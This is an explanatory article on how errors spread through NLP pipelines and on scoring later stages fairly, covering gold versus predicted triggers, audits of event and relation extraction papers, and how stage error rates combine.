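# Error propagation in NLP pipelines and the fair evaluation of later stages

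## What an NLP pipeline is and how an early error reaches the result

Natural language processing (NLP) is the part of computer science that deals with human language, including transcribing speech, translating text, answering questions and extracting facts from documents. Many NLP systems are pipelines, in which each stage works on the output of the one before. A program that turns company news into database entries might split an article into words, find the names of people and firms, find the events, and then work out who did what in each event. Every stage has its own model, so a team can build, replace and score it separately.

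In the course slides *Revisit the NLP Pipeline*, Min presents the pipeline as a way to break a complex job into stages that relatively simple models can handle. The drawback, according to Min, is that the errors in a stage's output are those caused by faulty input plus those the stage introduces itself. An upstream component (an earlier one that supplies input) can therefore lower the score of a downstream component (a later one that uses that input). Someone who sees only the downstream score cannot tell the two kinds of error apart.

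### The usual stages

A made-up sentence shows what the common stages do: "Ada Moreno is quitting Norvex after a long fight with its investors."

Tokenization splits the string into words and punctuation marks. Part-of-speech tagging labels each word with its grammatical class, such as verb for "quitting". Parsing identifies the grammatical structure, such as "Ada Moreno" being the subject of "quitting". Mention detection finds the stretches of text that refer to people or things ("Ada Moreno", "Norvex", "its"), and coreference resolution groups the mentions that refer to the same one, such as "its" and "Norvex". Semantic role labeling marks who does what to whom, in this case who quits and what she quits. Event extraction looks for events of certain types, such as someone leaving a job. It first finds the word that signals the event (the trigger) and then the participants (the arguments).

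Speech recognition turns sound into text, and optical character recognition (OCR) turns images of pages into text. Their errors are already in the text when tokenization begins. In a retrieval pipeline, a search component picks passages from a document collection, and a language model writes an answer from them.

A single large language model can now do many of these jobs in one pass, but the division into tasks has lasted. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), still covers tagging, parsing, semantic roles, coreference and speech recognition in separate chapters. Developers have also begun to build pipelines out of language models, where, for example, one model writes a plan and the next carries it out.

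### Gold input, predicted input and the counting of errors

Evaluators score each of these components by comparing its output with gold labels, which human annotators assign and the field treats as correct. The same labels can also serve as input to a downstream component. If the component receives them in place of an upstream component's output, it works on gold input, and its result is a gold-input score. If it receives the upstream component's actual output, errors included, it works on predicted input. The input gap is the difference between the same component's scores on gold and predicted input. An end-to-end score is the score of the final output when the whole system starts from raw text, speech or images.

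The scores themselves usually rest on three counts. A true positive is an item that the system reports and that the gold labels contain. A false positive is an item that the system reports wrongly, and a false negative is a gold item that the system misses. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, define the standard measures from these:

- Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)
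- Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of reported items that are right, and recall is the share of gold items that the system found. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower of the two. A precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.2 give an F1 of 0.33, while their ordinary average is 0.6. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is a poor measure when the target items are rare. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a million tweets, of which 100 are about a certain pie company. A classifier that never reports a match would miss all 100 and still be 99.99% accurate.

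### One sentence through event extraction

The Linguistic Data Consortium's *ACE (Automatic Content Extraction) English Annotation Guidelines for Events* (2005), which govern the annotation of a widely used dataset, define an event as a specific occurrence involving participants, and its trigger as the word that most clearly expresses that occurrence. *The Devil is in the Details* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual two-stage pipeline, in which event detection finds the trigger and its type, and event argument extraction then finds the arguments and their roles. In the paper's example, "quitting" triggers an End-Position event, with Elon Musk in the role of Person.

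The Moreno sentence works the same way. Suppose its gold annotation has one event, "quitting", with two arguments, Ada Moreno as Person and Norvex as Company. Under the scoring rule in *A Unified View of Evaluation Metrics for Structured Prediction* (2023), an argument counts as correct only if its trigger is correct and its position and role match the gold annotation.

With the right trigger, a competent extractor returns both arguments and scores two true positives.

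If the detector misses "quitting", the extractor has no event to work on and returns nothing, so both gold arguments become false negatives. No improvement to the extractor could change this.

In the third case, the detector finds "quitting" but also marks "fight" as an Attack, mistaking a quarrel for an assault. The extractor then looks for an attacker and a target and returns Moreno and the investors, both of which are false positives. Under the rule in *JSEEGraph* (2023), a paper on extracting entities, relations and events jointly, such arguments automatically count as wrong because the reference contains no event of that type.

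| Triggers received | Arguments returned | True positives | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "quitting" | Moreno (Person), Norvex (Company) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| none | none | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| "quitting" and "fight" | the same two, plus Moreno (Attacker), investors (Target) | 2 | 2 | 0 |

On a test set of three such sentences, one for each row, the extractor has four true positives, two false positives and two false negatives, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67. With gold triggers, the same extractor would score 1.00. The input gap of 0.33 is entirely error propagation, meaning downstream error that would not have occurred if the upstream output had been correct.

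The extractor can compensate for false triggers, but not for missed ones. Peng and colleagues argue that a good argument extractor should be robust to trigger noise, for example by returning no arguments for a false trigger. An extractor that did so here would avoid the two false positives and reach an F1 of 0.80. On gold triggers, it would tie with the first extractor at 1.00, because gold input contains no false triggers.

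How much an upstream error affects the downstream score also depends on the matching rule. Huang, Hsu and colleagues (2023) point out in *TextEE*, a benchmark for event extraction, that most earlier work checks an argument's position, event type and role but not whether it belongs to the right trigger. Suppose the detector assigns the End-Position label to "fight" instead of "quitting", and the extractor still returns Moreno as Person and Norvex as Company. The older rule counts two true positives, while the stricter scores proposed in *TextEE* count no true positives, two false positives and two false negatives. *Event Extraction in Large Language Model* (2025), a survey, still lists exact-match scores of this family among the standard measures.

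In practice, the gaps can be large. *Title2Event* (2022), a benchmark built on Chinese news titles, reports argument F1 for three systems on both kinds of trigger. These systems are far from the current state of the art, but they illustrate the measurement well.

| System | F1, predicted triggers | F1, gold triggers | Input gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqTag | 51.0 | 70.0 | 19.0 |
| SpanMRC | 57.4 | 78.6 | 21.2 |
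| Seq2SeqMRC | 58.2 | 80.5 | 22.3 |

The best system has the widest gap, but it is probably no more fragile than the other two. Each system keeps between 72% and 73% of its gold-input score, so the gap is wider mostly because that score is higher.

Errors at two stages can occur on the same sentence without one causing the other. Odd wording, for example, may cause the detector to fail on a sentence where the extractor would have failed even with the right trigger. Finding both errors in a list of outputs is therefore not enough to establish propagation.

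### What a later stage can do with a wrong input

The missed trigger left the extractor with nothing to work on, so it produced nothing. A later stage can also pass an error on, make it worse, or recover from it.

An error can change form as it passes through a pipeline. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 false statements at the first stage of a pipeline of four language-model agents that analyses company finances. A wrong figure went into a calculation, which was then written up as prose and approved as a conclusion. GPT-4o, acting as a checker, caught 72.0% of the planted errors at the first stage and 50.9% at the fourth. Almost a quarter (23.7%) survived undetected in the final output. Unlike an outright failure, which leaves a blank, these errors ended up as fluent sentences.

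Parsing shows most clearly how one error can grow into several. Some parsers build the structure of a sentence through a series of actions, each of which limits the later ones. *Tackling Error Propagation through Reinforcement Learning* (2017) distinguishes two ways in which one wrong action can lead to further errors. It may make several wrong arcs (links between words) unavoidable, or it may only create conditions in which the parser makes further mistakes. These errors spread between steps within a single component, but errors can spread between separate stages in the same way.

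A later stage can recover from an early error only if it has another source of information or enough context around the error to compensate for it. In *SLURP* (2020), a resource for testing systems that understand spoken commands, a language-understanding system called HerMiT recovered correct entities from faulty speech transcripts. The paper says HerMiT was more robust than a rival bottom-up system because it worked from the general scenario down to the specific entity. This explanation is plausible, but comparing two whole systems cannot isolate the order of decisions as the cause.

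In a more controlled test, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026, *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*) divided the work of solving arithmetic word problems among four language-model stages (extract, set up, compute, format) and planted a wrong intermediate step and a wrong answer in the first stage's output. When each later stage saw only its predecessor's message, three of the four models tested kept 23% to 37% of their accuracy without the fault. When all three later stages could also see the original problem, those models kept about 70%. The fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, did so poorly even without the fault that adding it did not detectably lower accuracy.

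Bu and colleagues replaced the words of the problem with blanks, keeping the number of word slots the same, and most of the benefit disappeared, so a longer prompt does not explain the difference. When they replaced the faulty message with an uninformative line, accuracy rose on two of the models and they detected no change on the other two. Recovery here therefore looks more like solving the problem again from the start than correcting the upstream error. A component that receives only the upstream output can't solve the problem again in this way.

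### Three questions for an evaluator

A later stage's score depends on both its own quality and the quality of its input, and two papers seldom use the same input. Huang and colleagues found that argument extractors that relied on gold entity annotations were being compared with others that did not. In their benchmark, they replaced these gold annotations with predicted labels. Peng and colleagues surveyed 116 papers and found that work on argument extraction alone nearly always tests only on gold triggers. They add that two extractors tested on different predicted triggers are not directly comparable either. If one paper reports an F1 of 60 and another reports 55, the difference may come from the extractors, the triggers, or both.

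What to do about this depends on what the evaluator wants to know, and there are at least three things worth knowing.

To compare components fairly, an evaluation must give them all the same input. Gold input shows how a component performs when its input is correct. Shared predicted input, a fixed set of upstream outputs given to every system, also tests how well the component handles upstream errors. The choice between the two can affect whether one system scores higher than another. In the three-sentence example, the two extractors tie on gold triggers but score 0.67 and 0.80 on the same predicted triggers.

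An end-to-end evaluation runs the whole system from raw input, so mistakes in early stages can affect the final score. *Project MOSLA* (2024), which recorded people learning a second language, tested its speech tools both on utterance boundaries drawn by hand and on boundaries from its own diarization stage, which decides who spoke when. Diarization errors raised the speech recognizer's character error rate by about 10% on average. What counts as a good end-to-end score also depends on how the output will be used. The researchers noted that some of the higher error rates for identifying speakers and languages may not matter to people who care only about what the speakers said.

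To choose which stage to improve, an evaluator needs to know how much the final output would change if each stage changed, which neither component scores nor end-to-end scores show. In the three-sentence example, perfect triggers would raise the first extractor's F1 from 0.67 to 1.00, while teaching the extractor to ignore false triggers would raise it only to 0.80, so the detector is the better stage to improve. An evaluator can get such figures by correcting one stage at a time, or can try error attribution, which means deciding which stage caused each wrong final output. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) used error attribution and traced the vast majority of unrecoverable failures to a flawed plan in the first step, although planning failed less often in code generation. Singh and Pawar likewise recommend prioritizing checks at the first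 handoff. However, they planted all their errors at the first stage, so their experiment could not have shown the value of a later check for errors that begin later.

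## How published comparisons of later stages went wrong

Several teams have checked whether scores are comparable across published papers on event extraction and relation extraction, the task of finding pairs of related entities, such as a person and their employer. Many scores were not comparable, for two reasons. Some components had received different input, with one using gold triggers and another using a detector's output. Others had received the same raw text, but the data had been prepared differently or the rules for what counts as correct were different.

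Most of the systems in these audits date from before 2023. Their scores are evidence about evaluation, not about what current systems can do.

### A survey of 116 event extraction papers

Peng and colleagues searched the ACL, EMNLP, NAACL and COLING conferences for event extraction papers published between 2015 and 2022, checked the topics by hand and kept 116. They then recorded how each paper, and its code if released, handled data and evaluation. A growing number of papers dealt only with argument extraction, and 95.45% of those tested only on gold triggers. That percentage would fit 21 of 22 papers, or 42 of 44, so it is based on a small number of papers.

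Papers on whole event extraction systems usually score arguments on predicted triggers rather than gold ones. Peng and colleagues found almost no direct comparisons between these papers and those that use gold triggers, so their count mainly shows a gap in the literature rather than false claims. A paper that tests only on gold triggers can report correct results for everything it measured, but readers can still go wrong by comparing its score with a whole system's or assuming that its ranking would hold in practice.

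To see how often that assumption fails, Peng and colleagues reran seven systems on ACE 2005, the most common dataset in the field, and scored the arguments with both gold and predicted triggers. PAIE extracts only arguments, so they gave it the triggers predicted by another system, CLEVE, while every other system used its own. The last column below is the predicted-trigger score divided by the gold-trigger score.

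| System | Trigger F1 | Argument F1, gold triggers | Argument F1, predicted triggers | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMCNN | 62.8 | 51.6 | 35.2 | 68% |
| EEQA | 69.1 | 63.9 | 45.0 | 70% |
| BERT+CRF | 69.2 | 64.3 | 47.1 | 73% |
| DMBERT | 69.4 | 67.2 | 47.2 | 70% |
| BiLSTM+CRF | 72.4 | 45.3 | 34.9 | 77% |
| CLEVE | 75.0 | 69.6 | 54.7 | 79% |
| PAIE | 75.0 (CLEVE's) | 73.2 | 56.7 | 77% |

DMBERT beats BERT+CRF by 2.9 points on gold triggers but by only 0.1 on predicted ones. The lead may shrink because the two detectors make different errors, rather than because DMBERT's extractor copes worse with bad triggers. Their trigger F1 is almost equal, but DMBERT's detector had a precision of 64.4 and a recall of 75.4, while both figures were about 69 for BERT+CRF. DMBERT's extractor therefore probably had more false triggers to deal with. This is uncertain, because the detectors' precision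 and recall had standard deviations of about three to four points over three runs.

The comparison of DMCNN with BiLSTM+CRF is easier to interpret. DMCNN leads by 6.3 points on gold triggers but by only 0.3 on predicted ones, probably because BiLSTM+CRF's much better triggers (72.4 against 62.8) make up for its weaker argument extractor. On another version of the dataset, DMCNN leads 50.1 to 45.2 on gold triggers but trails 34.0 to 36.2 on predicted ones. The scores on predicted triggers are the relevant ones for someone choosing a whole system, but they would mislead someone who needs only an argument extractor.

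Systems with better triggers tend to lose less of their gold-trigger score when they use predicted triggers. The predicted-trigger column therefore reflects both the detectors and the extractors and, like a whole-system score, does not isolate the argument stage. Running every extractor on every detector's triggers would separate the two effects.

CLEVE and PAIE are the only pair in the table with the same triggers, so their comparison is the cleanest. PAIE leads by 3.6 points on gold triggers, and its lead shrinks by almost half, to 2.0 points, on predicted ones.

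### One dataset in three versions

PAIE's lead over CLEVE looks far larger in the original papers, which report an argument F1 of 72.7 for PAIE and 61.1 for CLEVE. But PAIE's score comes from gold triggers and CLEVE's from predicted ones, and the two papers used different versions of ACE 2005.

The versions exist because the dataset is behind a paywall. Researchers can't share processed copies, so they share the scripts that produce them, which differ in what they keep. Peng and colleagues found three versions in repeated use. ACE-DYGIE has 6,040 arguments and ACE-OneIE has 8,055, both with 22 possible roles. ACE-Full, which also keeps times and values, has 9,683 arguments and 35 roles. Peng and colleagues could not match the data in 63% of the surveyed papers to any of the three. Huang and colleagues point out that even the same script can produce different data when run with another version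 of a software package that splits text into sentences and words.

With the triggers and the data under control, the comparison looks like this:

| Data and triggers | CLEVE | PAIE | PAIE's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published (different data and triggers) | 61.1 | 72.7 | +11.6 |
| ACE-DYGIE, gold | 71.4 | 73.8 | +2.4 |
| ACE-DYGIE, CLEVE's triggers | 54.8 | 56.5 | +1.7 |
| ACE-OneIE, gold | 69.6 | 73.2 | +3.6 |
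| ACE-OneIE, CLEVE's triggers | 54.7 | 56.7 | +2.0 |
| ACE-Full, gold | 76.2 | 65.0 | −11.2 |
| ACE-Full, CLEVE's triggers | 61.0 | 52.7 | −8.3 |

Gold triggers alone raise CLEVE's score on ACE-Full by 15.2 points, which is more than the whole published difference between CLEVE and PAIE, so the published scores are no basis for preferring PAIE. Switching to ACE-Full changes which of the two is ahead, but switching between gold and predicted triggers never does. For this pair, an audit that checked only for gold input would therefore have missed the larger problem, which was the version of the data.

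In *TextEE*, Huang and colleagues standardized the conditions further. They wrote one preprocessing procedure, stored the exact word positions so that everyone would get identical data, and split each dataset into training and test data in five different ways. They also gave similar kinds of system the same underlying language model. Under these conditions, no method was clearly best at detecting events or at extracting them end to end. Huang and colleagues suggest that earlier reported improvements may partly reflect the choice of dataset or how researchers split or preprocessed it.

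On argument extraction with gold triggers, by contrast, PAIE and another system, TagPrime, led on most datasets. On ACE 2005, two versions of TagPrime's argument extractor beat OneIE, which predicts triggers and arguments jointly, by 4.3 and 6.0 points on gold triggers. End to end, however, TagPrime scored 54.6 and OneIE 54.7. OneIE's triggers were 1.2 points better, so this again compares whole systems, each using its own triggers. Still, it shows that a clear lead on gold triggers can disappear in the final output, even after careful standardization.

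### Scoring rules that leave out some of the errors

Peng and colleagues found a scoring rule halfway between using gold input and using predicted input. When they reran DMCNN, its argument F1 was 43.2, although the original paper had reported 53.5. The likely reason is that some early papers did not count the arguments of missed events. Under this older rule, the rerun scored 53.9.

In the three-sentence example from the previous section, this rule would drop the two false negatives caused by the missed trigger and raise the first extractor's F1 from 0.67 to 0.80. The extractor does run on predicted triggers, but its score leaves out the effect of missed triggers, which are one of the two ways a detector can fail.

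A similar rule is still in use. *FinDialogLens* (2026) describes a system that finds requests for price quotes in traders' chatrooms and then extracts the final price and outcome of each trade. The system runs on raw messages, without gold triggers, but its argument accuracy covers only the requests that match a reference event. The paper reports request detection separately, but its argument accuracy still can't be compared directly with an ordinary end-to-end score.

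Rules about which event an argument belongs to can matter even more. The stricter scores in *TextEE* require an argument to attach to the right trigger, which changes some results drastically. On CASIE, a cybersecurity dataset, OneIE beats EEQA, a question-answering system, 55.3 to 54.0 under the older rule but loses 27.7 to 49.0 under the stricter one. Both systems had gold triggers in this test, so upstream errors can't explain the reversal.

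Finally, some systems classify a fixed list of candidate phrases, while others may return any stretch of text, so they can make different kinds of mistakes. If a system returns "as Chief Executive of" where the annotation has "Chief Executive", the evaluator has to decide how many errors to count. Peng and colleagues mapped all outputs onto the same list of candidates and discarded whatever did not fit. On ACE-Full, this raised PAIE's argument F1 by 8.4 points and lowered EEQA's by 6.9.

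### Relation extraction and the wrong baseline

In relation extraction, researchers did make explicit comparisons that were invalid. In *Let's Stop Incorrect Comparisons in End-to-end Relation Extraction!*, Taillé, Guigue and colleagues (2020) examined papers on systems that find the entities in plain text and then the relations between them. The problem was that relation scores differed in how many of the entity errors they took into account. Gold input was not the cause, since all these systems have to predict their own entities.

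Three criteria were in use. All of them require the right relation type, but they differ in what they demand of the two entities:

- **Strict:** the boundaries and the type of both entities must be correct.
- **Boundaries:** the boundaries must be correct, but the types do not matter.
- **Relaxed:** an entity of several words counts as correct if the system gives at least one of its words the right type.

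Suppose a system finds that Ada Moreno works for Norvex but labels Norvex as a place. The relation is correct under Boundaries but wrong under Strict. If the system instead labels only "Moreno" as a person and misses "Ada", the relation can still be correct under Relaxed but is wrong under the other two. Under a stricter criterion, more kinds of upstream error lower the relation score.

The most common mistake Taillé and colleagues found was comparing a new Boundaries score with earlier Strict scores. Three papers did this on the ACE datasets. Another paper's description of its evaluation suggested Strict, but its code checked only the last word of each entity and ignored the type. The paper also removed every sentence without a relation, which made the test easier. Both changes were almost invisible in the text, and Taillé and colleagues found them by reading the code.

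To measure the effect of the common mistake, they trained their own models and scored them both ways. On ACE05, Boundaries scores were 2.5 to 3 F1 points higher, a relative overestimate of about 5%. On CoNLL04, another news dataset, the scores barely differed. They suggest this is because each relation type in CoNLL04 always joins the same two entity types, so a model that gets the relation right will usually get the types right too. In ACE05, the part–whole relation alone can join nine pairs of types.

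In Taillé and colleagues' summary of published ACE05 results, the best Boundaries score is 63.4 and the best Strict score is 62.8. Subtracting the 2.5 to 3 point penalty for moving from Boundaries to Strict scoring would put the first result behind the second instead of slightly ahead. This correction is rough because the penalty comes from other models. Differences in training data could also change the order of such close results. Adding the validation data to the training set raised the Strict score of Taillé and colleagues' best models by about 1.5 points, and papers did not always make clear whether their models were trained this way.

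Taillé and colleagues recommend that every paper report the Strict score and full statistics for its data, with the Boundaries score optional. They reject the Relaxed score for end-to-end work because it doesn't test whether the system found where an entity begins and ends. They don't claim their list of errors is complete, since many papers had released no code to check.

### What re-scoring old outputs can reveal

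More recent audits suggest that the scoring problem persists. Hakim and Song (2026), in *Ranked by the Matcher*, looked at twelve systems and benchmarks for turning reports on cyberattacks into statements such as "APT29 uses Cobalt Strike". If the annotation has "APT29 deployed Cobalt Strike Beacon", whether the two match depends on the scoring rule. Only five of the twelve publications stated a rule precisely enough for someone else to apply it, although one person made this count from a single reading.

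Hakim and Song then scored the saved outputs of ten systems on 50 documents under eight rules. Of the 45 pairs of systems, 11 changed order depending on the rule. The same predictions from their own pipeline scored from 0.16 to 0.70 F1 across the eight rules.

The gold labels can have a similar effect. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) measured how much better two relation extraction systems did on relations within sentences than on relations across them. Under the original labels, this gap was clearly larger for one system. Under revised labels that added missing relations, the gap was about the same for both, though their predictions had not changed. Lu and colleagues used retrained versions of both systems because the released versions scored well below their published results.

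They found 13 changes of order, of which ten came from the threshold at which a system reports a relation and none from the scoring function. This seems to conflict with Hakim and Song's result, but the tasks differ. Several of the cyberattack systems describe relations in free text instead of choosing from a fixed list of types, so their scores depend much more on the matching rule.

Both audits work on saved outputs, which limits what they can establish. Re-scoring can expose a bad comparison between scoring rules because the predictions stay the same, but finding out what an extractor would have returned with different triggers takes a new run. Hakim and Song similarly point out that nobody can switch off one stage in someone else's finished output. To measure what a validation stage contributed, they had to build their own pipeline and turn that stage on and off over identical extractions.

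New runs have their own weakness, because the rerun system may differ slightly from the original. Peng and colleagues could not reproduce EEQA's published argument score of 53.1. They got 47.4, and running the released code directly gave almost the same score. Such an audit shows that a ranking depends on the conditions, but it is much weaker evidence of which system was better.

### The case for gold triggers alone

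Researchers who test argument extraction only on gold triggers have good reasons. They don't need to build or run a detector. The input is the same for everyone and stays the same, so a score from 2019 and one from 2026 can be comparable if the data and scoring rules also match. And the result concerns one task. If an extractor scores badly, the detector is not to blame. (Coreference researchers have had a similar dispute over gold mentions.)

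*MetaRigor* (2026) applies the same reasoning outside event extraction. It describes a system that automates meta-analysis, the pooling of results from many published studies. To compare it with three rival systems, the researchers scored the first stage, which selects the studies, separately and began the so-called end-to-end test at the next stage, data extraction. If each system had worked on its own selection of studies, no single reference answer would have fitted them all. From data extraction onward, every stage received the real output of the stage before it.

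These arguments support gold triggers as one test, but not as the only one. Testing with gold triggers doesn't measure how an extractor handles false ones, and an argument-only system's score on them can't be compared with the scores of whole systems. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that predicted triggers take extra work, so they released ready-made predictions from strong detectors as part of OmniEvent, a free evaluation toolkit. Like gold triggers, these predictions take little work to use and give every extractor the same input, but they also contain realistic errors. Peng and colleagues recommend reporting scores with both gold and predicted triggers.

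### Signs of change since 2025

A repeat of the 2023 count of papers would be the best evidence on whether practice has improved. Without one, individual papers are somewhat encouraging. *SciNLP* (2025), a benchmark of scientific articles, defines Boundaries, Strict and gold-entity scores separately. *EAGER* (2026), a paper on training event extractors, includes the attachment scores from *TextEE*. *A Multi-Domain and Multi-Task Generative Framework with Explicit Task and Domain Conditioning* (2026) covers gold triggers, predicted triggers and fully end-to-end extraction, and finds a clear gap between results with gold triggers and results in the other two settings.

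*Calibrated Typed Decisions for Entity, Relation, and Event Extraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also reports both kinds of score, which is useful because the two can rank systems differently. The four systems it tests were not trained on the seven target datasets, except that InstructUIE was trained on one of them, CASIE. The paper's own system, CALON, leads InstructUIE by 35.1 to 33.2 in average argument F1 on gold triggers but trails it by 11.5 to 14.3 on predicted ones. InstructUIE's training on CASIE accounts for this reversal. With CASIE excluded, CALON also leads on predicted triggers, by 10.9 to 8.4.

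On M2E2, a news dataset, the choice of triggers turns the ranking around:

| System | Trigger F1 | Argument F1, gold triggers | Argument F1, predicted triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructUIE | 0.0 | 50.2 | 0.0 |
| GoLLIE | 38.3 | 33.6 | 18.3 |
| CALON | 9.2 | 30.9 | 3.6 |
| GLiNER2 | 21.4 | 15.5 | 8.1 |

Given gold triggers, InstructUIE is by far the best argument extractor in this comparison, but it finds no triggers itself, so it extracts nothing when run as a whole system. On predicted triggers, the systems rank in the same order as their trigger scores. A paper that reported only the gold-trigger results would therefore have ranked InstructUIE first.

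The relation extraction results in the same paper are harder to interpret. One set of scores is labeled "gold entities", but only CALON and one rival, GLiREL, received gold entities as input. The other systems had to find entities themselves, and Wang and colleagues then matched the resulting relations to the gold entities and discarded any that didn't match. They state this openly, and CALON's lead on CrossRE, a group of six datasets, doesn't depend on it, since CALON averages 36.0 end to end and the best rival 10.6. But five other datasets have no end-to-end scores, because the annotators had marked relations only for selected pairs of entities, so the only like-for-like comparison on those datasets is with GLiREL.

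## How error rates combine across stages

How much a pipeline loses to early errors depends on how often each stage fails and whether the stages fail on the same items. Component scores measure only how often each stage fails, so estimating a system's accuracy from them requires assuming how much the failures overlap.

### The product rule and the chain rule

The usual assumption is that stages err independently, meaning that an item one stage gets wrong would be no more likely than any other to go wrong at the next stage if that stage received correct input. The system's accuracy is then the product of the stage accuracies. If four stages are each right on 90% of items, the system is right on about 66% of them (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656).

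If we don't assume that the stages fail independently, the same four scores allow a wide range of overall accuracy. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a theoretical paper on combining unreliable problem-solvers, proves that overall accuracy must lie between one minus the sum of the error rates and the accuracy of the weakest stage, which here means between 60% and 90%. It is 60% if no item fails at more than one stage, because the failures then add up, and 90% if all four stages fail on the same tenth of the items.

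The chain rule of probability gives the exact figure:

P(all right) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3)

The probability that every stage is right on an item is P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) and so on, where P(2 | 1) is the probability that stage 2 is right on an item that stage 1 got right, and the later terms work the same way. This holds however the failures overlap. The product rule also assumes that each conditional probability equals the stage's accuracy on all items. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) warns against this assumption for language models that build on their own earlier results. It derives a guarantee for a chain of stages and notes that the factors need not equal the stages' standalone success rates.

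Both rules give the probability that every stage is right. This equals the system's accuracy only if later stages never recover from earlier errors, but some do.

### A test on 1,001 utterances

Rayner, Carter and colleagues (1994) tested the product rule in *Estimating Performance of Pipelined Spoken Language Translation Systems*, using a system that translated spoken English about air travel into spoken Swedish. The experiment is still a good model of how to test for independence, though the system is long obsolete.

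The evaluation used 1,001 previously unseen utterances and split the processing into four phases. Speech recognition produced a transcript. Linguistic analysis used a general English grammar to turn the transcript into a representation of its meaning. The third phase, grammar specialization, checked whether a faster, cut-down grammar could still analyze what the general one could. The last phase, transfer and generation, produced the Swedish text.

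Skilled judges evaluated the result of each phase and corrected wrong results where they could. Processing then restarted from the corrected version. This made it possible to test whether an utterance that had failed at one phase was also harder for the next phase after the correction.

| Phase | Success, no earlier error | Success, earlier error corrected | Success, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
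| Speech recognition | – | – | 78.8% (789 of 1,001) |
| Linguistic analysis | 89.5% (706 of 789) | 63.7% (135 of 212) | 84.0% |
| Grammar specialization | 92.5% (653 of 706) | 74.8% (101 of 135) | 89.7% |
| Transfer and generation | 82.5% (539 of 653) | 63.3% (119 of 188) | 78.2% |

The 212 misrecognized utterances were harder at every stage. They failed linguistic analysis about 3.5 times as often as the others, even when the analyzer was given perfect transcripts of them. Error propagation can't explain this, because the transcripts contained no errors. The cause is shared difficulty, the tendency of the same items to be hard for several stages even when each gets correct input.

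The product rule, applied to the last column, predicts that the system will fail on 53.5% of utterances, but it actually failed on 46.2%. The chain rule uses the first success rate for recognition and the "no earlier error" column for the other phases. This gives 0.788 × 0.895 × 0.925 × 0.825 = 0.538, which is exactly the share of utterances that came through all four phases.

The experiment probably understates the dependence in one respect, because the last two rows exclude 160 utterances. The general grammar had no analysis for these, so the judges could not supply one. They would presumably have been hard for the later phases too, so including them would have lowered those phases' success rates and made the product rule's prediction even more pessimistic.

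Another feature of the system may exaggerate the dependence. The recognizer passed on several candidate transcripts, usually five to ten, and a later module chose among them by picking the most plausible analysis. If the grammar produced no analysis for the right transcript, this module could choose a wrong one that had an analysis, and the grammar's failure would be counted as a recognition error. But the system made this choice before transfer began, so it is much less likely to explain the 19-point difference in the last row.

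### Why the same items are hard for several stages

Utterance length is not the main cause of the discrepancy, although long utterances are harder for every phase. Rayner and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 688 utterances of one to ten words. The product rule predicted an error rate of 45.1%, and the actual rate was 37.8%. They describe this as a larger overestimate than before, 19% instead of 16%, but the difference is 7.3 percentage points both times. It looks larger only because short utterances fail less often overall. By either measure, removing the long utterances did not shrink the discrepancy.

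The researchers favor typicality as the explanation. Developers had trained or adapted all the components on similar data and had focused mostly on common phrasings. An utterance with common words is easier to recognize, and it probably also has a common construction that the grammar covers. This explanation is plausible and would apply to any pipeline whose components learned from similar text, but the researchers did not test it. A direct test would need components trained on deliberately different data.

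Rayner and colleagues conclude that early stages filter out the hard items and pass on the easy ones. They write that a component that looks mediocre on the full test set with correct input will therefore "always" do better on the items that reach it intact. "Always" is too strong, because the effect depends on the same items being hard for each stage.

The filter also makes it unfair to compare later stages only on the items that survived the earlier ones. The analyzer succeeded on 89.5% of the utterances that the recognizer got right. With a perfect recognizer, it would have succeeded on 84.0%, because the hard utterances would also have reached it. The same analyzer therefore looks 5.5 percentage points better after a worse recognizer. The older rule in event extraction that ignored the arguments of missed events has the same flaw, because a detector that misses the hard events can make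 the extractor after it look good.

One small study offers weak evidence of the opposite. In *Evaluating Commercial Spoken Language Translation Software*, Somers and Sugita (2003) had people paraphrase what they understood of 30 tourist phrases that a cheap commercial program had translated from Japanese into English. Speech recognition scored 97.0%, translation 80.1% and speech synthesis 95.6%. The product of these scores is 74.3%, but the full chain scored only 71.1%. Each test of the translation or synthesis stages had five participants, and the product rule doesn't strictly apply to the scores, which are average ratings or shares of correct word parts. The two-stage chains scored at or above their products (77.8% against 77.7%, and 79.4% against 76.6%).

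Failures also overlap in systems of language models. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of coordination among language-model agents, 67% of failed runs had failures at two or more of the four stages. This count doesn't distinguish runs that were difficult at several stages from runs in which a failure at one stage caused a failure at another. Rayner and colleagues could make that distinction because they corrected the input and reran the next phase.

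### What the input gap is made of

Their design also gives a formula for the input gap. Take a pipeline of two stages and four quantities:

- a = the accuracy of the upstream component
- r = the accuracy of the downstream component on items that the upstream component got right
- h = its accuracy on the items that the upstream component got wrong, after someone has corrected the input
- s = its accuracy on those same items with the input left wrong

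The downstream component scores r on a fraction a of the items, whether its input is gold or predicted. On the rest, it scores h with gold input but only s with predicted input.

Gold-input score = ar + (1 − a)h

End-to-end score = ar + (1 − a)s

Input gap = (1 − a)(h − s)

The first two phases of the Swedish translator provide a simple check, with a = 0.788, r = 0.895 and h = 0.637. Rayner and colleagues counted a misrecognized utterance as a failure of the whole system whatever happened afterwards, so s = 0. The gold-input score is 0.840 (841 successful utterances) and the end-to-end score is 0.705 (706 successful utterances). The gap of 0.135 comes from the 135 misrecognized utterances that the grammar could analyze once the judges had corrected them.

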